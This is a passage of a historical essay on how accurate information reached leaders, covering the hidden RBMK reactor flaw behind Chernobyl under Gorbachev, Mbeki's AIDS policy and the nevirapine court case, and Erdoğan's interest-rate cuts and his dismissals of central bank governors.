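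The designers do not seem to have expected a disaster when they kept quiet about the fault. They had never calculated how bad the effect could be, and many specialists thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The commission also traced their confidence to military reactors, whose years without accidents had persuaded them that correct instructions guaranteed safety. Admitting the fault would also have been awkward. The design broke the state's safety rules, but the official documents listed no violations, so nobody had to compensate for them. Until 1984 the nuclear safety inspectors belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design.

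The Communist Party had received other warnings about Chernobyl. The KGB reported faults in the plant's construction to the Central Committee on 21 February 1979, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station*. LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026) says the KGB did not send such reports to the ministry or specialists. These warnings were about the quality of the building work, which did not cause the explosion.

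### What reached Gorbachev in April

The first reports of the accident were wrong. *From the Diary of Vitaly I. Vorotnikov*, the notes of a Politburo member, records that Bryukhanov reported an explosion and a fire but said the reactor was apparently undamaged. A Central Committee official passed this to Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary for energy, who told Gorbachev at once. An urgent report from the power ministry followed, and the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* shows Gorbachev's name handwritten on it. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the ministry said the core was being cooled and the nearby town of Pripyat did not need to be evacuated.

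It is unclear whether Bryukhanov believed his own report, not knowing the reactor was gone, or knowingly distorted the information. The government corrected the error fairly quickly, and it evacuated Pripyat on 27 April. Gorbachev still had little information when the Politburo met on 28 April. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, asked whether such an event was unpredictable, and Gorbachev replied that they were "still just guessing", according to a record published by the National Security Archive. At the end of the month, Dolgikh told the Politburo that the reactor was "practically destroyed".

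The public learned of the accident later than it should have. The Soviet government made its first announcement on 28 April, only after Sweden had detected radioactive dust about 900 miles from the plant. Vladimir Gubarev, a *Pravda* journalist, told the Central Committee that the radiation levels in Pripyat had been clear within an hour, but that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

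The government also hid how much radiation people were receiving. On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted dose tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. In August officials planned to store contaminated meat and recommended mixing it with nine or ten times as much clean meat in sausages. The journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya, who published these secret records, thinks the new limits explain why hospitals soon began to discharge patients. The dates only partly fit, because the number of people in hospital rose from 3,454 on 6 May to 10,198 on 12 May, four days after the limits changed. Governments also commonly accept higher doses in an emergency. But concealing the new limits from the people they applied to was suppression, and Gorbachev took part. He attended some of these meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), and he signed a Politburo resolution on making meat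 from contaminated areas fit to eat.

### The Politburo meeting of 3 July

Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, presented the official investigation's findings to the Politburo on 3 July 1986. The National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* contains an extract from the secret minutes. Shcherbina first blamed the operators for "very crude" violations of the rules. But he also said that boiling raised the reactor's power twice as strongly as the design had predicted, and that the control rods could make this worse as they began entering the core. He said RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" and that an international inspection would condemn them. He recommended that the state build no more after completing the six already under construction.

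He also gave the Politburo figures that nobody had compiled for it before. Soviet nuclear reactors had gone through 1,042 emergency shutdowns in the previous five years, 104 of them at Chernobyl. Ministries had discussed individual incidents, but the government had never drawn general conclusions from them. Chernobyl's director and staff earned more when the plant produced more electricity.

Gorbachev asked the officials why the first news of the radioactive cloud had come from Sweden. Yuri Israel, the head of the weather service, answered that his staff had informed the Ukrainian government at 11:20 on the morning of the accident. Nikolai Slyunkov, the party leader in neighbouring Belarus, said nobody had told his republic. Bryukhanov said he had thought nothing could go wrong.

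Gorbachev's hardest exchange was with Aleksandr Meshkov, the first deputy minister of Medium Machine Building, who insisted that the RBMK was safe if operators followed the rules. Gorbachev replied, "You keep asserting the same thing you have been asserting for 30 years." Meshkov's superior, the minister Efim Slavsky, blamed a senseless experiment and said that dozens of these reactors worked well. Then Valery Legasov, a senior chemist at the Kurchatov Institute, said that specialists had known about the RBMK's weak spot for 15 years and admitted that he was partly to blame.

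Gorbachev had an earlier chance to hear a warning. In 1979 the journal *Kommunist* published an article by Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, arguing against placing many reactors together near cities. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*, by Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev, records that Gorbachev remembered the article and said that officials had then "gagged" Dollezhal. He also remembered an anniversary article in *Pravda*, signed by Legasov, that called the nuclear industry a benchmark of safety. Dollezhal's article was about where to build reactors and did not mention the control rods, but the party had known of his doubts and helped to silence him.

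### The account given in Vienna

Soviet specialists disagreed about the cause of the accident from the start. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the reactor's design was to blame, not the operators. He told the country's leaders the same on 9 May. On 5 May a commission under Meshkov had blamed an interruption in the flow of water, but the pumps' designers found no evidence of this. At the end of May, experts from the power ministry blamed the control rods, the effect of steam and mistakes by the staff.

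In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of the council that settled the official version, which blamed the accident entirely on the staff. Aleksandrov's institute had supervised the reactor's science, so he was judging his own work. In July the government publicly blamed "gross breaches" of the rules, as Papers Past's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident* reports, while officials still called this type of reactor safe.

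From 25 to 29 August, Soviet scientists explained the accident to foreign experts at an IAEA meeting in Vienna. Their report called the prime cause "an extremely improbable combination" of violations by the staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* noted that the authorities appeared to accept that steam could make the reactor's power surge. But the Soviet report did not mention the rods, which Shcherbina had described to the Politburo seven weeks earlier. Western analysts suspected the rods when their calculations could not reproduce the explosion without another cause, and Soviet experts confirmed the effect in 1987.

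The IAEA's advisers accepted the Soviet account in 1986 and revised their conclusions in 1992. The table compares the two versions.

| What Soviet experts said the operators did wrong | What the IAEA's advisers found in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade. | No rule forbade this before the accident. |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system. | The chief engineer could allow this and had done so. It did not affect the accident. |
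| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor. | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor anyway. |
| They left too few rods in the core. | They did, but nobody had explained to them why it was so dangerous. |

The IAEA's advisers still strongly criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot and going ahead at 200 megawatts, when the plan required at least 700. But they gave much more weight than before to the reactor's design, and they called it reprehensible that the fault in the rods had been known for so long and never corrected. The industry had also announced its main safety measures less than six weeks after the accident, which included keeping every long rod at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Shteynberg's commission thought this showed that the designers had already understood what was wrong.

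Soviet leaders had accurate information about the rods and withheld it from foreign experts in Vienna. The commission traced the decision to Aleksandrov's council and did not mention an order from Gorbachev. In June, Gorbachev had told the Politburo that allied governments should hear the truth "and not what our newspapers have written so far", according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*. Several of those governments were building nuclear stations to Soviet designs. Gorbachev heard Shcherbina in July, but the Vienna account still omitted the information about the rods.

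### Did the accident produce glasnost?

Glasnost, or openness, was Gorbachev's policy of letting people discuss the country's problems and publishing more of what the state knew. Twenty years after the accident, he called Chernobyl a "historic turning point" that had, "more than anything else", made much greater freedom of expression possible (quoted in Savranskaya 2020, *Top Secret Chernobyl*).

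The dates do not support the strongest version of this claim. *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened* (Hushtyn, 2021) points out that Gorbachev had announced glasnost in February 1986, two months before the explosion. Chernobyl was therefore an early test of the policy, and the government failed it. Gorbachev also had a reason to remember the accident as a turning point, because doing so made his reforms look like a necessary response to a disaster.

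The Soviet state stayed secretive about Chernobyl for longer than about many other subjects, which also suggests that the accident did not cause the openness. In June 1986 a department of the health ministry issued an instruction to tighten secrecy. In October some clean-up workers wrote to *Pravda* about their radiation sickness and poor medical care. The editor sent the letter to the Politburo, and the Central Committee passed a resolution condemning their treatment as "unacceptably heartless". In November 1988 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov complained to Gorbachev that officials were obstructing the publication of a nuclear engineer's account of the accident, and that foreigners knew more about it than Soviet citizens did. Members of parliament did not receive the secret records of the Politburo's Chernobyl group until 1991.

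The accident probably sped up glasnost, which had already begun. It gave Gorbachev an example of the damage secrecy could do and gave millions of people a personal reason to demand information. Savranskaya sees the arguments at the July meeting as an early effect of glasnost. When Slavsky complained there about "smart alecks" who judged everything, Gorbachev told him people could express their opinions.

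Over the following years the government disclosed much older secrets. Newspapers described Stalin's terror, and journals published the suppressed census of 1937. The government admitted in 1989 that the pact with Hitler had contained secret clauses dividing up eastern Europe, and in 1990 that Stalin's police had shot thousands of Polish officers at Katyn. These disclosures came from Gorbachev's wider reforms and from public pressure, which grew as people became less afraid, and had little to do with nuclear power.

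### What Gorbachev learned, and what it cost him

Gorbachev learned that the people who had assured him the reactors were safe were the ones who designed and ran them, and that even a plant director could be unaware of earlier accidents. His officials had passed on what they were told, and nobody above the ministries had checked it. The main failure before the accident was therefore that accurate information did not reach him. The leadership could have obtained some of it, including the KGB's reports and Dollezhal's article, but nobody had told Gorbachev about the flaw in the control rods.

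Gorbachev could accept evidence of the reactor's faults more easily than Stalin or Mao could have accepted bad news about their own policies. Others had chosen the RBMK long before he came to power, so admitting its faults did not discredit him. The radiation had reached Sweden, which made denial useless. The evidence also helped him against the old heads of powerful ministries who were blocking reform. He had put the rival ministries in the same room. The power ministry's experts wanted to blame the design and Slavsky's ministry wanted to blame the operators, so each had a motive to expose what the other left out.

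Gorbachev was less willing to blame the party. The National Security Archive notes that he attacked the nuclear industry for building reactors near cities as if the party leadership and Politburo had not approved the sites. Slavsky objected in the meeting to the idea that his ministry had operated outside the party's control.

Openness weakened Gorbachev's rule because the party's authority depended partly on what it had hidden. The Baltic republics had joined the Soviet Union under the secret clauses of 1939, and once the government admitted that the clauses existed, the republics' independence movements had a much stronger case. Chernobyl also created opponents. In a study after the accident, the CIA had expected public opposition to nuclear power to have little effect. In 1989 clean-up workers in Ukraine tried to organise an association across the Soviet Union to monitor the work and check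 how local officials spent the money. Party officials reported on its founder to Moscow. Partly free elections that year brought other critics into parliament, including Yaroshinskaya.

In August 1991 senior officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within days, but he never recovered his power, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, banned the Communist Party. That December Yaroshinskaya saw workers loading the parliament's archives into cars. An official told her she needed permission to copy the Chernobyl records from the body that had classified them, the party Yeltsin had banned. She copied them at a newspaper office. She kept the original of the first record and replaced it with a copy in her safe. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist the next day.

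## Thabo Mbeki and the science of AIDS

Thabo Mbeki, who succeeded Nelson Mandela as president of South Africa in 1999, governed a democracy with a free press, opposition parties and independent courts. Scientists could contradict him without the risk of arrest that Soviet geneticists had faced, and thousands did. He still questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government restricted drugs that would have kept many people alive. In 2002 the country's highest court ordered the government to lift one of the main restrictions.

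### What scientists knew by 2000

HIV attacks the immune system, using an enzyme called reverse transcriptase to copy its genes into the DNA of the cells it enters. Over several years the patient loses CD4 cells, which direct the body's defences. In the late stage, called AIDS, the patient falls ill with infections that a healthy person would fight off. Almost all scientists had accepted HIV as the cause of AIDS since the 1980s, as Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) note in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*.

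Antiretroviral drugs stop HIV from copying itself. Researchers tested zidovudine (AZT) on AIDS patients in a controlled trial in 1987 and published its side effects. A 1994 trial showed that AZT also reduced transmission from mother to child with little risk. Later studies found that combinations of three drugs worked very well.

Nevirapine was the simplest drug for protecting babies. The mother took one tablet when labour began, and the baby swallowed a few drops within 72 hours of birth. In a trial among women who breastfed, it cut transmission by 47 per cent compared with a very short course of AZT. In July 2000 the manufacturer offered it to South Africa free for five years, according to *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (No 2)* (2002), the Constitutional Court judgment that settled the dispute over the drug. Campaigners told the court that, by the government's own estimates,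 70,000 children a year were catching HIV from their mothers.

### What the dissidents claimed

A few scientists rejected this account but did not agree on an alternative. The report of the Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel (2001), which Mbeki set up, records their arguments. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg said that retroviruses, the family HIV belongs to, live in cells without killing them, and that people with antibodies to HIV should be protected from it. Roberto Giraldo thought immune deficiency in Africa had been rising since the mid-1970s and had causes other than HIV. David Rasnick argued that AIDS did not exist and would vanish at once if governments outlawed HIV tests and stopped the use of antiretroviral drugs. Etienne de Harven and Valender Turner said nobody had ever purified the virus.

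Luc Montagnier, whose group had first isolated HIV in 1983, replied that it was hard to find in the blood of patients without symptoms because it gathers in the lymph nodes. Laboratories could readily isolate it from people with full AIDS. Turner and Giraldo both conceded that positive HIV tests went together with AIDS. Rasnick's claim that antiretrovirals were killing patients fitted South Africa especially badly, because fewer than 3 per cent of those who needed the drugs were getting them in 2000.

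The dissidents asked one good question, about exactly how HIV destroyed CD4 cells. Scientists could not yet explain this, but doctors often establish a cause before they understand its mechanism, as they did with smoking and lung cancer.

### The panel and the Durban Declaration

Late in 1999 Mbeki told parliament that he had asked the health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, to look into the toxicity of AZT. He later said he had discovered AIDS dissidents on the internet, according to POZ's *An International Incident*. On 28 February 2000 an adviser to the health ministry announced an international panel on AIDS. JournAIDS's *2000* quotes Mbeki's spokesman, Parks Mankahlana, as saying that it would ask "whether HIV leads to AIDS" and even whether HIV existed.

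The panel first met in Pretoria on 6 May, with 32 of the experts Mbeki had invited. In *Remarks by President Thabo Mbeki at the First Meeting*, he quoted a poem by the Irish nationalist Patrick Pearse about a life spent attempting impossible things, which contains the question "Was it folly or grace?" He said he had often asked himself the same question in recent months. More than a third of the members were dissidents, according to POZ, so the panel made scientists look far more divided than they were.

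At the second meeting, in July, Malegapuru Makgoba, head of the country's Medical Research Council (now the SAMRC), presented figures on adult deaths. According to the council, he pointed to an extraordinary rise in deaths among young adults between 1990 and 1999 and said only AIDS could explain it. The government's statistical office disputed the council's interpretation, and the panel's report includes their exchange.

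The report appeared in March 2001, after the minister had sent it back for what she called "editorial changes of a non-scientific nature". *Report fudges issue as South Africa fights on against HIV* (Cherry, 2001) quotes the panellist Salim Abdool Karim as saying that the panellists had no control over how the report was compiled. The report gave separate recommendations from each camp and did not judge between them. One proposed experiment was to find out whether HIV or the drugs did more harm. The Presidential Advisory Panel on AIDS's *Conclusion* states that the split over the cause of AIDS overshadowed most of what the members agreed on about health policy. Mbeki's choice of members had made an unresolved dispute almost certain.

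More than 5,000 scientists signed the Durban Declaration, which *Nature* published shortly before an international AIDS conference opened in Durban, South Africa, in July 2000. The declaration called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous", as quoted by JournAIDS. It also accepted that malnutrition and other infections can make the disease develop faster, a point that Mbeki cared about. Jerry Coovadia, who helped convene the conference, said that the drafters had used the "least offensive language" possible, according to Health-e's *Scientists re-affrim assertion that HIV causes AIDS* (2000). He said the 160 South African signatories were most of the country's HIV researchers.

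Mbeki's office rejected the Durban Declaration. GayToday, a minor outlet, reports that a spokesman said Mbeki saw it as a political attack and would trash it. *Mbeki dismisses "Durban declaration"* (Sidley, 2000), in the British medical journal *BMJ*, reported that scientists feared the debate would lead to many deaths.

### Mbeki's reasons

On 3 April 2000, Mbeki explained his position in a letter to Bill Clinton, Kofi Annan and other world leaders, which was leaked to the *Washington Post*. In *Thabo Mbeki's letter* (2000), he pointed out that AIDS in the West had mostly affected gay men and that deaths there were falling, whereas in Africa it spread between men and women and was killing millions. He concluded that simply copying the Western response would be "absurd and illogical". Mbeki, who had spent most of his adult life fighting apartheid, also compared the pressure to shun the dissidents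 with the way the apartheid state had banned, jailed and killed people for their views. But the government could have ignored the dissidents when making health policy without silencing them.

That July he argued about AZT with the opposition leader, Tony Leon, in letters that Politicsweb's *HIV/AIDS* reprints. Leon wanted the government to give the drug to rape victims and had quoted Charlene Smith, a rape survivor, as saying it would protect 80 per cent of them from HIV. Mbeki accused the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, of exploiting people's fears to increase its profits, and warned politicians against becoming "marketing agents" for drug companies. He was also angry that Smith had described a culture in which rape was endemic. He thought such statements, along with "hysterical" estimates of HIV and older claims that the virus came from Africans and Haitians, strengthened a racist belief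 that most black men carried it.

Mbeki was right that the US Centers for Disease Control had said there were no data on whether antiretrovirals prevented infection after rape, and that Leon was wrong to say AZT boosts the immune system. But Leon replied that Mbeki had quoted only one side of an even-handed report, which still allowed doctors to prescribe the drugs. Mbeki also wrongly argued that AZT could prevent infection only if it worked like a vaccine. A vaccine prepares the immune system in advance, while an antiretroviral can stop the virus from multiplying before it establishes itself.

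Mbeki also overstated the contrast between Africa and the West. In July he wrote that there was practically no possibility of heterosexual sex causing an African-style epidemic in the United States, although in April he had cited an American report that attributed 10 per cent of some 700,000 AIDS cases, or about 70,000, to heterosexual contact.

Distrust of drug companies explains even less of the policy on nevirapine, because the drug was free. People who worked for commercial enterprises had also been asked not to sign the Durban Declaration.

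Mbeki repeatedly received accurate counsel. *Nature* printed an open letter answering him in April 2000 (*Editorial on AIDS in South Africa*), and members of his own panel gave him the evidence. He did not believe them, so the main failure was at the third step. In his letters he defended questioning the role of HIV more than he flatly denied that role, and he described his critics' view as "dogma". His distrust of Western accounts of African disease was an ideology in a loose sense. What he personally gained is less clear, though backing down would have been embarrassing.

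In 2001 ministers also tried to delay the release of a Medical Research Council report on AIDS deaths until December, according to Mason (2001) in *South African report shows devastating impact of HIV/AIDS*, an article on a socialist website. The *Mail and Guardian* newspaper published leaked details in September, and the report came out the next month.

### Nevirapine and the courts

In August 2000 Tshabalala-Msimang announced that the public health service would provide nevirapine only at research sites, two in each province. The sites covered about 10 per cent of births in public hospitals and clinics. Private doctors could prescribe the drug to any pregnant patient with HIV, but public doctors elsewhere could not, even if their hospitals already tested and counselled pregnant women. The first sites opened in May 2001, and some provinces still had none that August.

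The Treatment Action Campaign, an activist group that had been pressing the government since 1999, sued it on 21 August 2001, together with a doctor and a children's rights organisation. The High Court ruled for the campaigners that December. The government appealed, but a judge ordered it to start supplying nevirapine in the meantime, as HIVAN's *It's yes to Nevirapine in final blow to Dr No* (2002) reports.

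South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to health care and requires the state to take reasonable measures to provide it within its available resources. The Constitutional Court said judges were poorly placed to decide how to spend public money. It asked the narrower question of whether it was reasonable to withhold nevirapine from public hospitals that could already test and counsel patients. The table gives the government's four arguments and the court's answers.

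| Government's argument | Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Breastfeeding would cancel the benefit unless mothers also received formula milk and follow-up care. | Some babies would catch HIV from breast milk, but the drug would still save many. |
| The virus might become resistant to the drug. | Any resistance would probably be temporary, and an infected child was unlikely to survive. |
| Nevirapine might be unsafe. | Nothing suggested that a single dose did harm, and the government was already giving it to thousands of mothers and babies. |
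| The health service lacked the staff and money for a full programme. | This did not justify withholding a single dose where testing and counselling already existed. |

The judges thought the research sites themselves were sensible, since the government needed to learn whether formula feeding would work in places without clean water. But on 5 July 2002 they ordered the government to lift the restrictions without delay and to extend testing and counselling.

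The lawsuit made the government give reasons that judges could compare with the evidence, and none of the government's four arguments raised Mbeki's doubts about whether HIV caused AIDS. Its own protocol for the sites accepted that antiretrovirals reduce transmission from mother to child. Senior civil servants gave its main evidence, and neither the health minister nor any of her provincial counterparts submitted an affidavit.

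### Slow compliance

The High Court had told the government to submit its revised policy for inspection. The Constitutional Court dropped this requirement because the government had always obeyed its orders. Some provinces had begun to expand the supply of nevirapine before the judgment, and the national AIDS budget was rising from 350 million to 1 billion rand.

In November 2003 the cabinet approved a national plan to treat AIDS patients with antiretrovirals. Drug prices had fallen sharply and foreign donors were offering money, although in 2002 the government had obstructed a $72 million Global Fund grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal. By 2005 fewer than 30 per cent of pregnant women with HIV were still receiving drugs to protect their babies. Tshabalala-Msimang continued to promote lemon juice, beetroot and garlic, sometimes claiming they worked better than the drugs. The plan aimed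 to enrol a million patients by 2007–08, but by then fewer than half of those eligible were on treatment.

Mbeki's African National Congress won a larger majority in 2004, but the party itself forced him to resign in September 2008 after a long power struggle with Jacob Zuma, his former deputy. AIDS was not the main issue between them. Campaigners, judges and some provincial governments had done more than voters to change his AIDS policy, but they could not make a reluctant health ministry work quickly.

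### Estimating the lives lost

Chigwedere and colleagues compared the treatment South Africa provided between 2000 and 2005 with what they thought it could have provided. For each year they calculated:

lives lost = AIDS deaths × (feasible coverage − actual coverage)

Coverage is the share of people needing treatment who receive it. In 2005, for example, 320,000 people died of AIDS and coverage was 23 per cent, but the researchers thought it could have been 50 per cent. Multiplying the difference of 27 percentage points by the number of deaths gives an estimated 86,400 lives that could have been saved.

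| Year | AIDS deaths | Actual coverage | Feasible coverage | Lives lost | Babies infected unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 | 564 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 | 3,384 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 | 6,204 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 | 8,460 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 | 9,870 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 | 7,050 |
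| Total | | | | 334,300 | 35,532 |

The coverage figures are for adult treatment. For babies, the researchers assumed 60,000 infections a year, estimated how many more mothers could have received nevirapine, and multiplied by the drug's 47 per cent effectiveness. They put the total loss at 3.8 million years of life, counting 6.7 years for each untreated patient and 45 for each infected baby. "Lives lost" here means lives cut short, because treatment postpones death from AIDS.

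The estimate depends on how many patients South Africa could feasibly have treated. The researchers used Botswana and Namibia for comparison because these neighbours had similar epidemics and similar resources per person. By 2005 Botswana was treating 85 per cent of those in need and Namibia 71 per cent, so a limit of 50 per cent for South Africa looks cautious. But each of those countries had only about two million people, and South Africa had to find staff and clinics for far more patients. The estimate falls to 226,800 lives with a limit of 40 per cent and rises to 503,300 with a limit of 70 per cent.

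The estimates for the early years are also questionable, because Botswana itself did not launch its national treatment programme until December 2001. Leaving out 2000 and 2001 would lower the total by only 24,300 lives. More than three-quarters of the estimated loss came in 2003 to 2005, after the Constitutional Court's judgment.

The economist Nicoli Nattrass avoided the comparison with smaller countries by comparing South Africa with one of its own provinces, the Western Cape, which had defied national policy by providing the drugs. According to the campaign site AIDSTruth, she concluded that matching the province's rate would have prevented about 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007. These figures may be too high, because the Western Cape has better health services than most of the country. Both methods still put the number of lives lost in the hundreds of thousands.

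### What Mbeki has said since

On 7 March 2016 Mbeki published a letter defending his record. He wrote that he had never said HIV did not cause AIDS, only that a virus could not cause a syndrome. A syndrome is a group of illnesses or symptoms that occur together, and a virus that destroys the immune system can expose a patient to many illnesses. According to Bizcommunity's *Research body responds to Mbeki's letter on Aids* (2016), Karim, who had served on the panel of 2000, said the letter confirmed that Mbeki "remains firmly an Aids dissident". The Treatment Action Campaign's *Mbeki shows no remorse for role in AIDS deaths* (2016) called the letter part of an attempt to recast his presidency.

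By then South Africa had the largest antiretroviral programme in the world, according to SANAC (2016), the country's national AIDS council. Life expectancy had returned to its 1994 level by 2015. Mbeki later spoke about AIDS again at the University of South Africa, where he is chancellor. The South African Medical Research Council replied that his position had not changed since his presidency, and that his remarks could harm more than five and a half million South Africans who were taking antiretrovirals.

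## Erdoğan and interest rates in Turkey

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who has led Turkey since 2003, first as prime minister and then as president, holds that high interest rates cause inflation. Nearly all economists think that high rates reduce it. Between 2019 and 2021 he dismissed three central bank governors, and from September 2021 the bank cut its rate while inflation rose. Official inflation reached 85.5 per cent in October 2022. In June 2023, weeks after winning re-election, he let a new finance minister raise rates, but said he had not changed his opinion.

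### Why economists expect cuts to raise inflation

A central bank sets a policy rate, the interest rate on its short-term loans to commercial banks, and the banks pass changes on to savers and borrowers. Savers care about the real interest rate, which is roughly the interest rate minus inflation. If a family keeps 100,000 lira in a bank that pays 14 per cent while prices rise by 36 per cent a year, it has 114,000 lira after a year, but goods that cost 100,000 now cost 136,000. The family does better to spend the money at once or change it into dollars. Extra spending pushes up prices directly. Selling lira weakens the currency, so imports cost more, and Turkey imports much of its energy and raw materials. Higher inflation then lowers the real rate further.

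To stop this, a central bank has to raise its rate by more than inflation has risen, a rule that economists call the Taylor principle. A simple version is:

policy rate = normal real rate + inflation target + response × (inflation − target)

Suppose the normal real rate is 2 per cent, the target is 5 per cent and inflation rises to 10 per cent. With a response of 1.5, the bank sets its rate at 14.5 per cent. The real rate is then 4.5 per cent, and people borrow and spend less. With a response of 0.5, the bank sets its rate at 9.5 per cent, and the real rate falls to −0.5 per cent when the bank needs to restrain spending. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee (2022), in *Exchange Rate and Inflation Under Weak Monetary Policy*, found that Turkey's response fell below 1 during the 2010s and eventually became negative, meaning the bank cut its rate as inflation rose.

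### Erdoğan's theory

Erdoğan reasons that businesses pass the interest on their loans on to customers, so lower interest rates should mean lower prices. He also expects cheap credit to create jobs, and a weak lira to help exporters and discourage imports. Interest does add to firms' costs, but many of them also import fuel and materials, which a weaker lira makes more expensive.

Erdoğan also opposes high interest rates on religious grounds, because Islam forbids usury. "As a Muslim, I'll continue to do what is required by nas," he said in December 2021, using an Arabic word for Islamic teachings (Bloomberg, *Turkey's Erdogan Says Islam Demands Lower Rates and So Does He*). He has called interest rates "the mother and father of all evil" and complained of an "interest rate lobby". Aykan Erdemir, an expert whose views appear in Young (2021), *Why is Turkey's President Cutting Interest Rates*,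 considers "interest rate lobby" a veiled reference to a Jewish conspiracy.

In a 2018 newspaper column, Cemil Ertem, one of Erdoğan's economic advisers, offered a more academic defence by citing the neo-Fisherian economists. They start from the fact that, over the long run, the interest rate equals the real rate plus expected inflation. If growth determines the real rate, a permanently lower interest rate must come with lower inflation. Gürkaynak and his co-authors accept the equation but point out that cutting rates lowers inflation only if the public believes the government is now aiming for lower inflation. If people instead conclude that the bank has stopped fighting inflation, they expect higher prices and act on that expectation.

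In the autumn of 2021, as Turkey's central bank cut its policy rate, interest rates on five-year government bonds and consumer loans rose because lenders expected more inflation. The cuts therefore did not even make long-term borrowing cheaper.

### Three governors

In 2018 the central bank's governor, Murat Çetinkaya, raised the policy rate by 11.25 percentage points, to 24 per cent, to halt a currency crisis. Inflation fell from 25 per cent in October 2018 to 15.7 per cent, but the economy went into recession. The Cyprus Mail's *Turkey's central bank governor was sacked after resisting 300 point rate cut* reports that the government asked for a cut of 3 points in June 2019. The bank's committee voted four to two to leave the rate unchanged. Çetinkaya refused to resign, and Erdoğan dismissed him on 6 July.

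Treasury officials disputed this account, which came from anonymous sources, but Erdoğan largely confirmed it. Toksabay and Coskun (2019), in *Erdogan says Turkish cenbank chief ousted for refusing rate cuts*, report that he told his party's lawmakers, in reference to the ousted governor, "We told him that the rate cut would help inflation to fall." Erdoğan did not believe the bank's experts, who had given him their judgement by refusing the cut.

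Çetinkaya's deputy, Murat Uysal, took over, and the rate was down to 10.25 per cent by November 2020. State banks had sold about $130 billion since 2019 to support the lira, which cut the country's net reserves by about three-quarters. In early November senior members of Erdoğan's party, including the former finance minister Naci Ağbal, warned him about the reserves, the falling lira and a failure to secure more foreign funding. Erdoğan summoned Uysal on 6 November and replaced him with Ağbal within hours. Two days later Berat Albayrak, the finance minister and Erdoğan's son-in-law, resigned.

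Three people told Reuters that Erdoğan had been misled (*Erdoğan's snap economic rethink 'prompted by bleak briefings'*). One said he "was always given polished information from one side". If so, he had been acting on distorted information and changed course as soon as he learned the truth. But the central bank had published figures all year that showed reserves falling. Albayrak and Ağbal also led rival factions in the party, so sources close to the party had a reason to blame Albayrak and excuse the president. Three months later Erdoğan publicly defended the dollar sales, which makes it harder to believe that they had shocked him.

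As central bank governor, Ağbal raised the interest rate to 15 per cent in his first month. He warned that inflation rises again when a central bank gives up tight policy too early (Daily Sabah, 2021). On 18 March 2021 he raised the rate by 2 percentage points to 19 per cent, and two days later Erdoğan dismissed him. When markets reopened, the lira lost 15 per cent within minutes.

Coskun and Spicer (2021), in *'The last straw'*, found that the rate rise was only part of the reason Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal. Ağbal had also irritated him by beginning a review of the dollar sales, which could have led to an outside investigation of Albayrak's time in office. Ağbal had told the president's office about the rate rise beforehand and heard no objection. The dismissal therefore protected Erdoğan's family and party as well as his theory about interest rates.

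### The cuts of 2021

The next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, was a former lawmaker from Erdoğan's party who had written newspaper columns arguing that high rates cause inflation. He held the rate at 19 per cent for six months, and in August his committee promised to keep it above inflation. Erdoğan was publicly demanding cuts. In September, when the latest inflation figure was 19.25 per cent, the bank cut its rate to 18 per cent. Three more cuts brought it to 14 per cent in December.

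The price of a dollar more than doubled between September and 20 December, when it passed 18 lira. On 8 December Erdoğan blamed rising prices on greed and the cost of imports, and asked the public to trust his "new economic model", according to Duvar English's *Erdoğan asks Turks to trust new economic model as lira weakens*. Leading business groups criticised the policy. Global Voices' *The Turkish Lira continues to lose value at a breakneck pace* (2021) quotes a letter warning that the programme would not reach its goals. Erdoğan called it an attack on the government.

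On the evening of 20 December the government offered to protect savers who kept their money in lira. They would receive either the ordinary interest or the percentage rise in the dollar, whichever was higher, and in the most common version the Treasury paid the difference:

Treasury's payment = deposit × (rise in the dollar − interest rate)

Under the guarantee, a saver with 100,000 lira on deposit at 14 per cent would receive 150,000 lira if the dollar rose by 50 per cent. The bank would pay 14,000 of the 50,000 lira gain and the Treasury 36,000. If the dollar rose by 10 per cent, the Treasury would pay nothing. The guarantee moved the risk of a falling lira from savers to taxpayers, with no limit on how much taxpayers might have to pay. The guarantee, a large sale of reserves and pressure on big depositors together calmed the currency, though at the end of 2021 a dollar still cost about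 60 per cent more lira than at the start of September.

Inflation reached 36 per cent by the end of the year and peaked the following October. The table shows how far the policy rate fell behind. The last column subtracts past inflation from the policy rate, which only approximates the real interest rate because savers care about future inflation.

| Date | Governor | Policy rate (%) | Annual inflation (%) | Real rate (points) | Source |
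|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Çetinkaya | 24 | 15.7 | +8.3 | Cyprus Mail |
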